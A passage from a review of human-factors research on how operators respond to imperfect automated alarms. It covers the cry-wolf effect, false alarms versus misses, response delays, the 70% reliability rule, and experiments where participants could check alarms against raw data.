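The Berlin results, in which trust did not mediate the response, are evidence against this view. Wiczorek and Manzey asked students to mark their trust in the red light on a 20-centimetre line, then compared the marks with the students' responses in the next block. The correlations imply that little of the effect of estimated PPV on the response rate passed through trust. Trust correlated at 0.30 with estimated PPV and, with that estimate held constant, had a standardised effect of about 0.17 on the response rate. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.05, out of a total effect of 0.65. Wiczorek and Manzey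 report that Bustamante also found little evidence of mediation in 2009, using structural equation models, which estimate several such paths at once.

Experiments by Eric Chancey's group suggest otherwise. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, 44 people worked on a flight simulation while a signalling system gave warnings that were 90% or 60% reliable. Trust, measured halfway through, partially mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and colleagues (2017) then proposed that trust plays this mediating role only if people have a clear choice about whether to depend on the system and take some risk by doing so. To study this, they divided 88 participants into a high-risk and a low-risk group. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey (2016) suggests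 revising training and design advice that assumes trust causes people's responses whatever kind of error the system makes.

The Berlin students risked little, since they lost only points for a wrong decision. They also could not compare the alarm with other data, and Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that this kept them from forming the trust that comes from understanding how a system works.

The trust scale may have caused another problem. Students trusted the red light least at a PPV of 0.5, so trust fell and then rose as the PPV increased, and a linear analysis will understate a relationship of that shape. Chancey's group compared only two levels of reliability, both above one half, where trust probably does rise with reliability. The two sets of results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. A trust rating is still a poor guide to whether an operator will answer an alarm, because "I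 trust it" can mean that the alarm is usually right or only that it is predictable.

In *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, Rieger, Koob and colleagues (2022) studied the decision itself instead of relying on ratings. They used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as noisy evidence building up gradually until it reaches one of two limits, such as "danger" or "no danger". Someone who leans towards one answer starts closer to that limit and needs less evidence to reach it, while clearer evidence moves a person towards the correct limit faster. Researchers can estimate the two effects separately because each changes choices and response times in a different way.

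Both effects appeared. People needed less evidence to agree with the alarm system than to disagree with it, and they gathered evidence faster when the system was right. Leaning towards the alarm can be rational. If both errors are equally bad and the PPV is 0.9, a person should start out strongly inclined towards "danger", but at a PPV of 0.1 the same inclination would be a mistake. The model assumes that people have some evidence of their own, so it applies to operators who can look at the situation and not to the Berlin students, who had only the red light.

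## How much do false alarms slow the response?

An operator who answers every alarm can still answer too late. In a 1995 experiment, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the warnings were true, and slowly when only 25% were. The delay varies between experiments because it depends on what else people are doing and what they lose by waiting.

### Cancelled threats

Early research on the cry-wolf effect was about fear. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) described experiments in which people expected something unpleasant, learned that it was cancelled, and later faced a similar threat. The experiments tested how the cancelled threat changed people's fear of the second one, and Breznitz called this change the false alarm effect.

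Studies of this kind measured fear by heart rate, as in an earlier experiment by Hess and Breznitz. Ninety-six people waited six minutes for an electric shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did another stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. After the task ended, their heart rates indicated less fear of the shock than those of people who had only waited. Relief that the task was over evidently reduced their fear of the shock, although no threat was cancelled in this experiment.

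A calm person may still leave the building when the alarm sounds, so later chapters of Breznitz's book examine protective behaviour, including behaviour under time pressure. They also examine whether explaining a false alarm restores a warning's credibility. The book discusses differences between people, which were not visible in the Berlin averages, only near the end.

### Quick responses, slow responses and few in between

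Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, timed people's responses to warnings with different PPVs while they did a tracking task in the background. Bonuses and penalties depended on both tracking accuracy and response speed, so participants had to weigh one against the other.

Response times were short when the PPV was high and mostly long when it was low. At middle-to-low PPVs, some warnings got a quick response and others a slow one at the same PPV, with few response times in between. Manzey and colleagues report that quick responses predominated at PPVs of 0.39 and above, with a clear shift to slow ones at 0.25, the lowest value tested. The shift could have come anywhere between those two values.

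An average response time is misleading when some responses are fast and the rest are slow. If half take one second and the other half take nine, the average is five seconds, even though no response took close to five seconds.

Getty and colleagues concluded that the participants' strategies were close to the best possible under the experiment's payoffs. A simple calculation shows how this can produce quick responses at one PPV and slow ones at another. Suppose that responding at once costs S points in the main task, and that a person can avoid this cost by waiting t seconds for a better moment. If the danger is real, each second of delay costs k points. Waiting is then the better choice when

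PPV × k × t < S

which is the same as

PPV < S / (k × t)

If S is two points, t is six seconds and k is one point a second, the threshold is a PPV of one third. At a PPV of 0.25, waiting loses 1.5 points on average and saves two, so waiting is better. At 0.39, it loses 2.3 points, so responding at once is better. These payoffs are invented, and different ones would change the threshold. The values of 0.39 and 0.25 likewise depend on one experiment's payoffs and are not constants of human behaviour.

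The calculation may also explain the two clusters. Near the threshold, a slightly harder moment in the tracking task is enough to make waiting worthwhile, so the same person may respond quickly to one warning and slowly to the next. Two groups of people with different thresholds would produce the same pattern. Unlike answering some alarms and ignoring others, switching between quick and slow responses can be sensible even when all the warnings look alike, because they arrive at different moments in the main task.

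### Why people wait instead of ignoring the alarm

An operator who leaves a task halfway loses time even if they only check whether the alarm is true. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, points out that people need time to find their place again when they return. An operator who finishes a calculation before checking the alarm avoids most of this delay.

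An operator may also have good reason to put another task ahead of the alarm. Wickens and Colcombe told their student pilots to prioritize tracking slightly over detecting conflicts, in line with the rule that flying the aircraft comes before navigating. They thought pilots would probably check most alerts eventually, but after "a cry-wolf delay".

In some tasks, such as judging a possible collision, waiting also brings better evidence. Automatic alerts involve the same trade-off between accuracy and time. Colcombe notes that an alert that sounded just before a collision could be right every time, but would leave the pilot little time to steer clear. Waiting helps only if the situation becomes clearer before it becomes dangerous. The Berlin students would have gained nothing by waiting, since they had no other evidence about a container.

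Wickens and Colcombe's pilots could see the traffic and learn more by waiting, and they complied less when the alert gave more false alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite the study as evidence that false alarms slow people down. But the alert's PPV fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, and both values are far above the 0.39 at which quick responses predominated in Getty's experiment. So a PPV that is high enough for a prompt response in one task may be too low in another. The comparison is also weaker because it is between two separate experiments rather than within one.

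In the first experiment, the pilots' average response times were between 7 and 10 seconds, even though a new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds.

It is less clear whether the delay protects the main task. Wickens and Colcombe reported that tracking improved when the alert became more prone to false alarms. Colcombe's dissertation reported larger tracking errors and poorer memory performance with more false alarms, in four experiments with the same kind of cockpit display. The results may differ because lowering the alert threshold has two opposing effects. The system misses less, so pilots need to watch the traffic less while it is silent, but it also interrupts them more often.

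### What a heavier workload does

Bliss and Dunn (2000) examined the role of workload in alarm mistrust. According to Roden's *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), they found that people responded less often, less accurately and more slowly as the total number of alarms and the number of false alarms rose. The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment were also slower when the tracking task was harder, although they could check the traffic themselves.

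In the calculation above, a harder main task raises S, the points lost by responding at once. If S doubles from two points to four, the threshold rises from one third to two thirds. An operator with little to do would respond immediately to an alarm with a PPV of 0.5, while a busy operator would delay. Both would respond immediately at a PPV of 0.9 and delay at 0.25. If people reason at all like this, workload should make the most difference to alarms that are true about half the time.

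False alarms also take up operators' time. Suppose a plant has one real danger an hour, its alarm always detects it, and each alarm takes two minutes to deal with. At a PPV of 0.5, there are two alarms an hour, which take four minutes. At a PPV of 0.05, there are 20, which take 40 minutes. At the lower PPV, the operator has less reason to hurry to each alarm and also less time for it. Laboratory experiments do not always reproduce this lack of time. In Berlin, the groups with the least reliable alarms had the fewest alarms, so the results may understate how much a low PPV would slow people in a real control room.

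### When 96% of alerts are false

Few experiments have used alarms that are nearly all false, although this is normal in computer security. Roden worked as a security analyst at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, where the monitoring system raised about 100 alarms a day for only two to four actual incidents. For a master's thesis, Roden simulated such a system and tested 51 people on it, most of them undergraduates.

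Each participant reviewed 50 alerts about "impossible travel", or logins to one account from two distant cities within a short time. Each alert listed the cities, the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, the time between logins and the likelihood that the user had disguised their location with a virtual private network. Participants used a written guide to decide whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst or dismiss it. They had no other task and no time limit. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 96% were false for the other.

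| Measure | 50% of alerts false | 96% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Average time for the whole task | 13.95 minutes | 19.25 minutes |
| True alerts escalated | 84% | 98% |
| False alerts dismissed | 68% | 74% |
| Average precision (share of escalated alerts that were true) | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Sources disagree about the 96% figure. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes the same experiment but says that 86% of the second group's alerts were false, with seven true and 43 false, where the thesis has two and 48. The thesis figure is more likely to be right. According to the thesis, the second group saw every false alert in the full set of 73, and the breakdown by type in *Cry Wolf* adds up to 48 false alerts and 25 true ones. The results also fit the thesis figure. Only one person in the second group missed a true alert, and only once. If each person saw two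 true alerts, the group caught an average of 98% of them, as in the table, whereas with seven the average would be above 99%.

The second group took 38% longer, or about 22 seconds per item compared with 16. But Roden had mistakenly put all 20 students from an information security course in the first group, and most of the 11 people who had volunteered outside class were in the second. The volunteers took 23.6 minutes on average. If all 11 had been in the second group, its other 15 members would have averaged about 16 minutes, only two minutes more than the first group. False alerts may have slowed people down, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

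The fall in precision mostly reflects the lower base rate of true alerts. If the first group had judged two true and 48 false alerts with the same accuracy, they would have escalated between one and two of the true ones and about 15 of the false ones, for a precision of about 0.10. The second group's precision was slightly better, at 0.17. Its members dismissed false alerts at least as well as the first group did, so their low precision isn't evidence that they had become careless.

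The 98% is also weak evidence for Roden's suggestion that false alerts sharpen people's attention, because the second group saw only two true alerts, one of which Roden had designed to be obvious, while the first group had 25 to find. Roden notes that an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, published in 2018, had the opposite result. Thirty people each examined 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. People were slowest and least accurate when attacks were rarest.

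The second group escalated about 29% of its alerts, although only 4% were true. One participant said that few alerts seemed certain to need escalating, but that they had escalated many more to avoid missing a threat. This resembles the Berlin students' reluctance to ignore a red light. However, escalating made no extra work for the participants, because an imaginary senior analyst would handle the rest.

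A cry-wolf effect also had little chance to develop. Participants had to respond to every alert, the session lasted well under an hour, and those with 96% false alerts reported no more frustration or mental effort than the others. Only two participants had worked in cyber security, and both were in the first group. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes, as future work, a test of alert handling with 40 people, including 15 practitioners.

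### Late answers and missing answers

Suppose one operator answers every alarm after 20 seconds, and another answers half of them after five seconds and ignores the rest. The first has a better response rate but a slower response time. If dangers take 10 seconds to cause harm, the first operator is always too late, while the second responds in time to half of them. If they take a minute, the first responds in time to all of them and the second still to only half.

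Researchers who measure only speed can mistake a worsening response for an improvement. An operator who answers 60 alarms in five seconds each and 40 in 20 seconds each averages 11 seconds. If the operator then stops answering those 40, the average drops to five seconds, because unanswered alarms have no response time.

Response rates have the opposite weakness, since a very late answer may be counted as a success or, where there is a deadline, as a refusal. In Berlin a container left after five seconds, so a student who would have reworked it after six was recorded as having let it pass. The word "compliance" can also obscure the difference between speed and response rate. Colcombe uses it for how quickly and accurately a person responds to an alert, while Manzey and colleagues use it for whether the person takes the action the alarm calls for.

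A better measure is the share of alarms that people answer within the time the danger allows. For alarms that need some thought, it also helps to separate the time before a person looks at the alarm from the time spent examining it. Getty's participants had a reason to put off responding, whereas Roden's had nothing else to do and so probably spent the extra time examining the alerts. Changes in the two times can also cancel out. Someone who used to wait 10 seconds and then study an alarm for 20 may come to wait 25 seconds and glance at it for five. The total is still 30 seconds, but the person has almost stopped checking. Roden's software recorded when participants opened each alert and when they decided, which is enough to detect such a change.

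## Do false alarms do more harm than missed dangers?

A missed fire is worse than a false fire alarm, but designers also need to know which error does more harm to how people use the alarm afterwards. In the best-known direct comparison, students whose alarm's only errors were false alarms did worse than students whose alarm's only errors were misses. Yet in a cockpit study, student pilots did better with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each.

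### Meyer's proposal

Meyer proposed in 2001 and 2004 that false alarms and misses affect different behaviour. After many false alarms, people would comply less, answering late or not at all when the alarm sounds. While it is silent, they would have no new reason to worry, so they could give their other work full attention. After many misses, people would still answer promptly but rely less on silence. They would keep checking the instruments for missed dangers, and their other work would suffer.

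A perfectly rational operator would behave this way. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out the calculation for somebody who has an alarm and can also see some of the evidence. Let L be how many times likelier that evidence is if there is danger than if there is none. With C and M again standing for the costs of a needless response and a miss, the operator should act when

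L > (1 − p)/p × C/M

Here p is the chance of danger before the operator looks. It equals the PPV after an alarm and 1 − NPV during silence. If the two errors are equally bad, a PPV of 0.75 means the operator should act on an alarm unless the evidence favours safety by more than three to one. An NPV of 0.9 means the operator should act during silence only if the evidence favours danger by more than nine to one. Each calculation uses only one of the two predictive values.

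However, a detector that gives more false alarms may have a lower NPV, because each extra false alarm replaces a correct silence. Suppose that half of all events are dangerous and the hit rate is 0.8. If the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the NPV falls from 0.82 to 0.67, so people should rely less on silence. At a base rate of 5%, the same change lowers the NPV only from 0.99 to 0.97. In many experiments half of the events are dangerous, so researchers must hold the NPV constant to find out whether false alarms alone weaken reliance on silence.

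### An alarm that only cries wolf and one that only misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested an alarm that gave false alarms but never missed a danger, which kept its NPV at 1. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge left its safe range, and the students had to press a key as soon as they noticed. One group had no alarm. The other three groups had voice alarms, one perfect, one whose only errors were false alarms and one whose only errors were misses. Both faulty alarms were 60% reliable overall.

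| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Missed failures | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Students' sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time on trials with a true alarm | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

(The response time for the group without an alarm comes from the corresponding trials.)

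As Meyer predicted, misses did not slow students' responses to true alarms, but false alarms made those responses take about four times as long. Students who got false alarms were also less accurate than those with no alarm. They agreed with 35% of the false alarms, even though their gauge showed nothing wrong. Students whose alarm erred only by missing failures caught 95% of those failures.

The tracking results did not fit Meyer's proposal. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. If false alarms leave reliance intact, the students who had false alarms should have tracked as well as those with a perfect alarm. Instead their average error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with misses and no more than 131 in the other two groups. The difference from the group with misses was not statistically significant, but the false-alarm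 group was clearly worse than the group with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues concluded that misses weaken only reliance, whereas false alarms weaken both reliance and compliance.

The tracking result has another possible explanation. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and 12 seconds after the start, so a student who glanced at the gauge early in a trial may have been preparing for an almost certain alarm rather than doubting the silence. Dixon and colleagues considered this possibility but noted that preparation should have made the responses faster, and they were slower. Tracking was also worse in trials where the alarm never sounded, though each student had only eight of these and could not know in advance which they were.

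The students' answers also suggest that false alarms did not make them rely less on the alarm. When the alarm was correctly silent, students who had experienced 32 false alarms agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 93% for those with the perfect alarm. False alarms may therefore have drawn students' attention to the gauge without making them more likely to disagree with the alarm when it was silent.

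The group with misses had an alarm that sounded in only one trial in ten. This was close to having no alarm, and the group's accuracy and overall response times did not differ significantly from those of the group without one. The experiment therefore compared an alarm that constantly interrupted people and gave them little information with one that rarely interrupted them.

### Other tests of the proposal

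Earlier studies with simulated drones had mostly supported Meyer. In Dixon and Wickens (2006), the two errors had largely separate effects, although false alarms seemed to affect reliance a little as well. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked people's eye movements. Misses drew their eyes away from a surveillance task, and false alarms delayed the shift of attention after an alert, as Meyer's proposal predicts. But Dixon and colleagues later cited the same eye movements as a sign of crossover, because frequent false alarms also drew attention towards the instruments. None of these studies had many errors of either kind, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

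In Rice (2009), people searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and somewhat reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and somewhat reduced compliance. Compliance and reliance seem to be separate responses that both also depend on a person's general opinion of the aid, which any error lowers.

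The Berlin experiments found no sign that false alarms weaken reliance. Even students whose red lights were false half the time let at least 90% of the green-lit containers pass. An earlier study by Gérard and Manzey (2010) covered the same range of PPVs and NPVs. According to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), its participants changed their behaviour strongly in response to small differences in the NPV, but not to similar differences in the PPV. Reliance dropped by about a quarter when the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.93, while compliance dropped by about as much only when the PPV fell from 0.9 to 0.7.

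That fall in the NPV means about four missed faults per 100 containers instead of one. False alarms also became slightly rarer, so reliance should have risen if they were the main influence on it. But these experiments are not a clean test of crossover, because the PPV and the NPV always moved in opposite directions. A high NPV could have hidden a small loss of reliance caused by false alarms.

Schuler also pooled earlier experiments and found that reliance rose slightly more steeply with the NPV (a slope of 0.89) than compliance did with the PPV (0.74). In a new experiment with 125 participants in five groups, people adjusted to the PPV when the alarm sounded and to the NPV when it was silent, which again supports Meyer.

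### Are false alarms simply easier to notice?

False alarms are easier to notice than misses, because they interrupt people, who can often see at once that nothing is wrong, while a miss may never be discovered. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms might therefore make people trust the whole system less, even when it is silent. Rice and McCarley (2011) found some support for this, since the crossover shrank when the aid did not display its false alarms as explicit messages.

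Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested the idea in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* by making both errors equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures, half of which contained it. Two seconds before each picture, a cue indicated whether the digit was there (red) or not (green). After every answer, the students learned whether they had been right. For two groups, the cues had an NPV of 0.9, with a PPV of 0.75 in one group and 0.95 in the other. For the other two groups, the cues had a PPV of 0.9, with an NPV of 0.75 in one and 0.95 in the other.

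The researchers measured reliance by comparing how much evidence students needed to report a 3 after a green cue with how much they needed in blocks without cues. The green cue was right 90% of the time in both groups that differed in PPV, so by the formula above, both should have demanded much stronger evidence after it. Only the group with a PPV of 0.95 clearly did, while the group with a PPV of 0.75 showed no measurable reliance on the green cue. The NPV, by contrast, had no detectable effect on compliance.

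So false alarms can weaken reliance even when they are no easier to see than misses. It is less certain that misses don't affect compliance, because each group had only 15 students and Wiczorek and colleagues tested the two effects separately, without testing whether one was larger than the other. People may also pay more attention to warnings than to reassurances even when both are equally visible, in which case a false warning would still make a stronger impression than a false reassurance.

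The researchers suggested instead that people fear missing a danger more than responding needlessly. Any sign that a system is faulty would then make them doubt its silences before its alarms. If so, the crossover should grow when a miss seems more serious. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, gave 72 students a similar search task, described to half of them as cancer screening and to the rest as sorting two types of tissue. Students could give up two points for a second look at a picture. In both versions, a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10.

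Among students whose aid was prone to false alarms, those who thought they were screening for cancer often took a second look after both kinds of cue. Those who thought they were sorting tissue did this much less often. A third version of the aid was right 80% of the time whichever cue it gave, so a second look was equally useful after either. Students still took more second looks when it indicated no target. This favours fear of misses over noticeability as the explanation, as Wiczorek and Meyer cautiously conclude. But there were only about 12 students for each combination of aid and description, and the statistical tests did not confirm that the balance between second looks after each cue differed between aids.

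### When more false alarms helped

Wickens and Colcombe called the alert in their first experiment "miss-prone", although it made equal numbers of misses and false alarms. The pilots in the second experiment, whose alert had a lower threshold, did much better. Their sensitivity to conflicts (d′) was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment. An unbiased observer who sees equal numbers of conflicts and safe passes would be correct about 95% of the time at the higher sensitivity and about 83% at the lower. Their tracking error was also 11% lower, which fits Meyer's proposal.

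The gain in accuracy is surprisingly large, since the second alert was only slightly better than the first at distinguishing conflicts from safe passes. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the gain, but some of it may come from differences between the two groups of pilots. The cry-wolf effect was weak. With the ordinary on-off alert, response times suggested that pilots in the second experiment complied more, not less.

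These results need not conflict with those of Dixon and colleagues. In the cockpit, the alert prone to false alarms had a PPV of 0.72, and the odds of a conflict nearly doubled when it sounded. In the gauge experiment, the false-alarm group's alarm had a PPV of 0.56, and the odds of a failure rose by only a quarter when it sounded. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems that warn of rare dangers, whose PPV may be well below 0.5.

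Designers seldom choose between equal numbers of false alarms and missed faults. With the Berlin detector at a base rate of 5%, an engineer who wanted to raise the hit rate from 0.8 to 0.9 would have to lower the threshold until the false-alarm rate rose from 0.40 to about 0.57. In 200 containers, the alarm would then catch one more fault and give 33 more false alarms. Even this gain depends on how people respond. If they answered 45% of true alarms before the change and 40% after it, they would deal with as many faults as before. If their response rate fell any further, they would deal with fewer, despite the higher hit rate.

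### The 70% rule

Some designers would like a simpler test of whether an imperfect aid is worth having. They usually use Wickens and Dixon's 2007 threshold, which holds that an aid with overall reliability below about 70% is worse than none. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at this figure.

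Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. Later accounts differ on whether these came from 16, 20 or 22 studies. Wickens and Dixon usually scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. According to Schuler, reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the scores.

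Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with stricter selection, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They also used a finer measure, the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations. Their line crossed zero at 0.65, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the published version of the gauge experiment. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate.

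The rule also doesn't account for the range of results in the gauge experiment. Both faulty alarms were 60% reliable, but in Rein and colleagues' table their effects on performance range from a loss of 2.4 standard deviations with false alarms to a gain of 0.4 with misses.

Rein and colleagues also found no statistically reliable link between an aid's PPV and its benefit. In one visual search study in their collection, the aid had an overall reliability of 75% and a PPV of only 0.23, yet it improved performance by one to two standard deviations. The students had no other task, so false alerts probably did little harm. The rule also does not apply to an operator who has only a red light to go by, because Wickens and Dixon left out studies in which people could not see the underlying data for themselves.

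Another weakness of overall reliability is that the score depends on which safe outcomes count as correct decisions. Rein and colleagues found this when they applied their estimate to a program that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. If they counted every pair of aircraft that passed safely without a warning as a correct decision, the program scored above the top of their confidence interval. If they counted none of them, it scored below the bottom, even though its warnings were the same. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which safe passes were close enough to count.

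Later researchers have nonetheless used 70% as a threshold. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, cite it as the point where automation becomes useful, and chose reliabilities from 62% to 70% to study how trust changes below it. Over that narrow range, the PPV of their threat detector rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Participants received 36 false alarms and eight true ones at 62%, and 20 false alarms and 40 true ones at 70%.

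*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) describes the figure as an average over very different studies and says it needs testing before anyone applies it to a particular job. *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks* (Xu, Ma and colleagues) reports such a test, in which people had to recognise types of vehicle. A 70% reliable aid helped them, a 50% reliable one hindered them slightly but not significantly, and the break-even point was about 55%.

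## What changes when operators can check an alarm against raw data?

Many operators have instruments besides the alarm. A pilot can look at the traffic display, and a plant operator can read a gauge. When the Berlin researchers gave students a way to check each container, hardly anyone ignored the alarm, even when nine in ten alarms were false. The cry-wolf effect returned only when the students also had another task. But being able to check doesn't always prevent mistakes. Airport screeners who could see the whole X-ray image missed more knives when a bomb detector marked the wrong part of it.

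### Comply, ignore or check

An operator with access to the raw data can comply with an alarm, ignore it, or cross-check it against the data before responding. Manzey and colleagues describe this decision as having two steps. The operator first judges the alarm by its record, following it at once if it is nearly always right and ignoring it if it is nearly always wrong. The operator takes the second step, spending time on the data, only if the record falls between these extremes.

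The cost rule for alarms that nobody can check extends easily to this case. Suppose that a check always reveals the truth, and let V be the value of the other work lost while making it. With C again the cost of a needless response and M the cost of a miss, ignoring an alarm costs PPV × M on average and complying costs (1 − PPV) × C. Checking is the best choice when V is smaller than both:

V < PPV × M and V < (1 − PPV) × C

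In the simulated chemical plant, C and M were four points each. Students earned about 0.14 points a second from chemical orders, so they could lose about 1.1 points by spending eight seconds on a check. Such a check is worthwhile when the PPV is between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. At a PPV of 0.1 or 0.9, a student would give up 1.1 points to avoid an average loss of 0.4. Manzey and colleagues likewise expected checks to be most common at a PPV of 0.5 and rarer towards 0 and 1.

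### Three experiments with a check

The second Berlin experiment had 80 students, 16 at each PPV. To check a container, a student opened a menu, picked the container from a list and waited two seconds for a coloured picture of the heat inside, which was always accurate. The student then clicked to rework the container or let it continue. All this took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on chemical orders. The detector, the scoring and the five-second limit for reacting to a light were the same as in the first experiment.

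Checking was the most common response to red lights at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, and its frequency did not differ significantly across that range. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, only two of the 32 students ignored more than half of their red lights in the second block, and none ignored nearly all of them. Students also ignored red lights less often with practice. They mostly complied without checking only at a PPV of 0.9, where just five of the 16 did so nearly every time in the second block.

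As a result, students made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They were right about 98% of red lights at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. At 0.9, answering every red light without checking the raw data would have been right 90% of the time, slightly better than the students did, so some of them must have let true alarms pass.

In the third experiment, with 60 students, each check covered pressure as well as temperature and took about 14 seconds. The students made slightly fewer checks than those in the second experiment, and the longer check reduced checking of green lights more clearly than of red ones. The pattern across PPVs was much the same. Three students ignored more than 80% of their red lights, one each at PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

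The fourth experiment, with another 60 students, added a third task: replacing the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. Now the students with a PPV of 0.1 ignored most of their red lights, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. The students with a PPV of 0.7 mostly complied without checking. The table shows the most common response in each group.

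| Experiment | PPV 0.1 | PPV 0.3 | PPV 0.5 | PPV 0.7 | PPV 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no check | Ignore | Ignore | About even | Comply | Comply |
| 2: 8-second check | Check | Check | Check | Check | Comply |
| 3: 14-second check | Check | Check | Check | Check | Comply |
| 4: check and an extra task | Ignore | Check | Check | Comply | Comply |

### Why the extra task mattered more than the longer check

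Students' behavior barely changed when the check took almost twice as long, but it changed a good deal when they had one more task. One possible reason is that the longer check did not make them lose more points. Students in the third experiment sent an average of 59 chemical orders, the same number that students in the second experiment sent in their first block. If each check had taken six more seconds away from the orders, the number should have fallen. Perhaps the next container did not arrive until the student had finished with the current one. A longer check would then have lengthened the session and left about as much time for orders as before.

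The coolant task, by contrast, made the students' time more valuable. They had earned about 88 points a block from orders alone, but in the fourth experiment they earned about 163 from orders and coolant together, so each second spent on a check could lose them nearly twice as many points. By the rule above, this narrows the range of PPVs at which checking is worthwhile, and students did stop checking most alarms at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.7. Manzey and colleagues also thought that the added workload made decisions at the extremes more rational.

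The students with a PPV of 0.1 apparently chose to ignore their red lights. If they had been too busy to react within five seconds, unanswered red lights should have become common in every group, but they remained rare at PPVs from 0.3 to 0.9.

Heavier workload also made students more willing to accept a green light without checking. In the second experiment, they checked almost no green lights when the NPV was 0.98 but about 40% when it was 0.93. In the fourth, the same fall in the NPV raised the share only to about 9%. The groups were small, with 12 students at each PPV in the last two experiments. Even so, the difference between the second and fourth experiments in how checking varied across the groups was statistically significant for both lights.

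Other experiments mostly agree that being able to check alarms weakens the cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek and Meyer cite a 1996 experiment by Bliss, Jeans and Prioux as evidence that people check most alarms from an unreliable system instead of ignoring them. Gérard and Manzey reported in 2010 that access to raw data reduced the effect. Bustamante (2005) tested alarms with a PPV of 0.18 and, according to Manzey and colleagues, found that people with access to raw data were better at telling true alarms from false ones.

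The engine experiment by Bustamante and Bliss is a partial exception. Its alarms also had a PPV of 0.18, and students could bring up the oil temperature and pressure with one key press. Yet they did not look at these readings for 46% of the warnings, even though the scoring favoured investigating them. An easy check is evidently not enough when people have too much else to do. The students had several flight-like tasks to do at the same time, so this result resembles the fourth Berlin experiment more than the second.

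### The price of over-checking

Manzey and colleagues use the term "over-checking" for students' habit of checking alarms that were almost certainly false. In the first experiment, students with PPVs of 0.5 or less had sent about 75 chemical orders a block. Those who could check alarms sent about 61. The 14 lost orders, 19% of the main task's output, were worth about 21 points.

At a PPV of 0.3, students gained more points by checking than they lost through lost orders. A student who ignored all 47 red lights in a block would have been right about 70% of them, while students who could check were right about 95%, a gain of about 47 points. At 0.1, being right about 98% of the 42 red lights instead of 90% gained only about 13 points. The students therefore checked too much at 0.1, but hardly at 0.3. These figures are rough because they compare two different sets of students and use the average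 loss of orders for all three groups. The loss would also be larger if checking lengthened the blocks.

The trade-off can also be measured in containers and orders instead of points. At a PPV of 0.1, checking caught about three more faulty containers per block than ignoring every light, with about four fewer chemical orders completed for each extra container caught. If a faulty container could poison somebody, catching it would be well worth four late orders.

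The time operators spend checking for each danger they find rises quickly as dangers become rarer. With eight-second checks, it is 16 seconds at a PPV of 0.5, 80 seconds at 0.1 and more than 13 minutes at 0.01. Designers can reduce wasted checks by combining checks with a likelihood alarm, which has three or more levels showing how probable the danger is.

### Why people check some unlikely errors and accept others

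A student who ignores a red light at a PPV of 0.1 has a 10% chance of missing a fault, and one who complies at a PPV of 0.9 has the same chance of reworking a good container. Students lost four points for either mistake. Yet in the second experiment they checked nearly every time at a PPV of 0.1, and often complied without checking at 0.9. Some of this difference remained under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, where students checked significantly more red lights at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7.

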